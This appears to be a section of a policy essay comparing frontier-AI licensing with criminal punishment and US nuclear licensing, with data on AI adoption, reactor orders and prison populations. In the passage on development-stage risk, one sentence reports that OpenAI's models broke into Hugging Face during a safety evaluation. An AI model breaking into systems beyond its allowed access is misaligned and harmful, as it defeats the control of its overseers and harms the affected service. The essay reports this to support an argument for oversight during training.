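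It would be easy to credit the wrong cause for the rapid growth of AI use in South Korea. Microsoft lists a new AI law among the government policies behind it, but also reports that OpenAI's models had become far better at Korean, which is a simpler explanation than the law. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

About 43% of American workers used AI in their jobs in 2026, compared with 32% in the six European countries that Bick and colleagues surveyed. Britain is one of the six and is outside the EU, which weakens the case for blaming European regulation. Euronews (2026) reports that, according to the research, the way European businesses are structured may explain the gap.

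Rules may matter more in high-stakes work. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that safety concerns, often backed by regulation, already slow AI adoption in fields such as medicine. That seems to contradict the idea that approval attracts hospitals, but one of the essay's own examples shows why a hospital might want an independent test. Epic, a medical software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A good outside test could have kept it out of hospitals and made them more willing to buy a better one.

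### One model, many users

A prison sentence confines one person, but a developer can release one model to millions, so testing costs much less per person. If a court had to spend $500 assessing each defendant before imprisoning them, it would have a reason to imprison fewer people. If a developer spends $20 million testing a model that 100 million people use, testing costs 20 cents per user. The cost of testing will therefore hardly limit the use of a popular model.

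Decisions are also more concentrated in AI than in sentencing. A harsh sentencing law takes effect through thousands of separate cases, and local officials can soften it, which is partly why Minnesota sends far fewer people on probation to prison than Idaho does. A single decision about an AI model can affect everyone, whether it is a refusal that protects them or a mistaken approval that exposes them to harm. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a state can release a prisoner it should not have locked up.

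Some of the danger doesn't depend on the number of users. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that an advanced AI system could do serious harm while its developer is building and testing it. OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face during a safety evaluation, which supports his point. A licence that applies only at release could reduce use without addressing this danger. Amodei's proposal addresses it better because it would let the government stop training as well as release.

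### Nuclear power

American nuclear power is the hardest precedent to reconcile with the view that approval expands an industry. Power companies needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it, yet reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s (Montgomery and Quirk, *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, 1978).

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 31 | 0 |
| 1969 | 8 | 0 |
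| 1972 | 38 | 5 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 |

Power companies cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, according to *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011). Builders started only two projects between the 1990s and 2020. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that the builders abandoned one in 2017 after spending $9 billion, and that the estimated cost of the other had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion by 2020.

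Costs began rising well before orders stopped. The reported cost of a new reactor rose from $217 per kilowatt of capacity in 1972 to $560 in 1976, much faster than general inflation. Montgomery and Quirk warn against using earlier figures because manufacturers had sold the first large reactors for far less than they cost to build. The shortest construction time doubled from four years in the late 1960s to eight in the mid-1970s, according to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023).

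The Institute for Progress mostly blames regulation for the cost increases. The number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often changed the rules while a plant was half built, so workers had to remove or redo finished work. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increases before 1970 to bottlenecks in construction and supply, but think licensing changes dominated after that. Opponents of the plants had pushed for many of those changes, including environmental reviews and stricter safety standards.

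The Institute for Progress also says that regulation caused at least 30% of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1988, citing Eash-Gates and colleagues. But the 30% figure in that study is for the airtight building around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017, and that building's direct cost was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant. For whole plants, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules caused some of that, but the study doesn't establish how much.

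Koomey and Hultman put more weight on demand and finance. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to about 3% after the oil crises of the 1970s. Power companies usually aim for 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by 1975 they had 35%. By the end of September 1974 they had postponed construction of 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Interest rates later reached about 20%.

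Orders for American reactors collapsed four years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and roughly 40% of cancellations also came before it. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet, but it can't explain these earlier losses. It may still have prevented a recovery.

Demand and finance explain the timing best. Orders peaked in 1972 and 1973, when licensing had already become stricter, and collapsed soon after the first oil crisis. Regulation probably explains more of the rise in costs, which made it harder for the industry to recover.

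The two causes also made each other worse. Suppose that a company borrows $1 billion in equal yearly amounts to build a reactor and pays all the interest at the end:

| Interest rate | Total cost if construction takes 5 years | Total cost if it takes 12 years | Increase from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $1.08 billion | $1.25 billion | 16% |
| 10% | $1.22 billion | $1.78 billion | 46% |

If regulators cause the delay, the same rules do almost three times as much damage when interest rates are high, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame between regulation and finance.

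Nuclear power shows that a licensed industry can stop growing, but AI is less vulnerable to the same problems. Every reactor needs its own site, licences and years of construction, while a developer can copy a model after getting it approved once. Demand for AI is also rising quickly. The closest parallel to the nuclear industry's problems would be a government repeatedly changing its safety rules during a long, expensive training run.

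Even in nuclear power, a drop in new orders did not reduce use. The existing reactors became safer and more reliable, and by about 2000 they averaged more than 90% of capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. A halt to new frontier models would similarly leave the old ones on sale. The US government now wants to speed up nuclear licensing, partly to supply electricity for AI, according to the association's *US Nuclear Power Policy*.

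### The fall in imprisonment since 2009

Prisons can shrink too. The number of people in American prisons fell by 25% between 2009 and 2021 and then rose by 4% by 2023, according to The Sentencing Project's *America's Incarceration Crossroads* (2025). Much of the decline came in 2020, when the number dropped by 14%, mainly because prisons admitted fewer people during the pandemic, as Pearce notes. Leaving out that year, the prison population in 2021 would have been this share of its 2009 level:

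0.75 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 87%

About half of the fall in the prison population happened in ordinary years. Between 2007 and 2022, the number of people in prison for drug offences fell by 46%, and the number for property offences by 50%. The number for violent offences fell by only 11% from its 2009 peak. This pattern fits the reforms of the period, such as Proposition 47, which mostly reduced penalties for drug and property crimes.

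Falling crime probably made reform easier, but it did not reduce imprisonment by itself. Between 2009 and 2023, 38 states reduced both crime and imprisonment, according to FWD.us' *Protecting Safety and Defending Justice*. But crime had been falling since 1991, and the prison population kept growing for almost two more decades. States with larger drops in crime also didn't always have larger drops in imprisonment. California's imprisonment rate fell by 46% and its crime rate by 21%, while Oklahoma's imprisonment rate fell by 17% and its crime rate by 40%.

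California's prisoners won a lawsuit over crowding, and by 2023 the state held 45% fewer prisoners than at its 2006 peak. Some of that decline came before the Supreme Court's 2011 decision and some during the pandemic, but the overall drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that such lawsuits always lead to more imprisonment. New York and New Jersey have each cut their prison populations by more than half since 1999.

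The decline may not last. Montana's prison population grew by 32% between 2018 and 2023. Alabama expects its own to grow by almost a third in five years and is building a new prison for more than $1 billion. The number of people in prisons and jails nationwide rose by 2% between autumn 2022 and spring 2024, according to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Jail and Prison Populations Have Decreased Since 2019*.

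In 2009, after the prison system had grown for 37 years, an observer might have concluded that reform could never shrink it. Binding safety rules for frontier AI have existed for a much shorter time, so it is too early to conclude the same about them.

### Which routes carry over

The table sets out whether each route from punishment also exists in AI. A route can carry over and still add very little use.

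| Route | Example from punishment | Does it carry over to AI? | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution: people turn to something the measure doesn't block | Life without parole in place of execution | Yes, but it mostly moves use from one model to another | One cancelled model, with no figures on where its customers went |
| Net-widening: a milder measure reaches new people | Probation for people who would not have gone to prison | Partly. Staged access let some organizations use a model early, but most would probably have got one within months | A few releases by two companies, and guesses about what they would have done otherwise |
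| Added capacity: the remedy makes later growth easier | New cells after lawsuits over crowding, though they added few prisoners | Partly. Tests don't build data centres, but some safety research makes models more useful | Good experiments on model quality, and rough guesses about the effect on use |
| Enforcement: carrying out the measure adds to the system | Prison terms for illegal gun possession | Yes, on a small scale, through monitoring and cyber defence | Rough estimates with several invented inputs |
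| Buyer confidence: approval attracts cautious customers | No close equivalent, except judges who favour humane programmes | Yes. It is probably stronger in AI, mainly among hospitals, banks and governments | Evidence from heart stents and small experiments with labels, but no AI sales data |
| Displacement: a weak limit prevents a stricter one | California's milder reforms may have prevented the release of older prisoners | Possibly, though tests seem to have helped the case for binding limits so far | The events of 2026, and bills that Congress has not passed |
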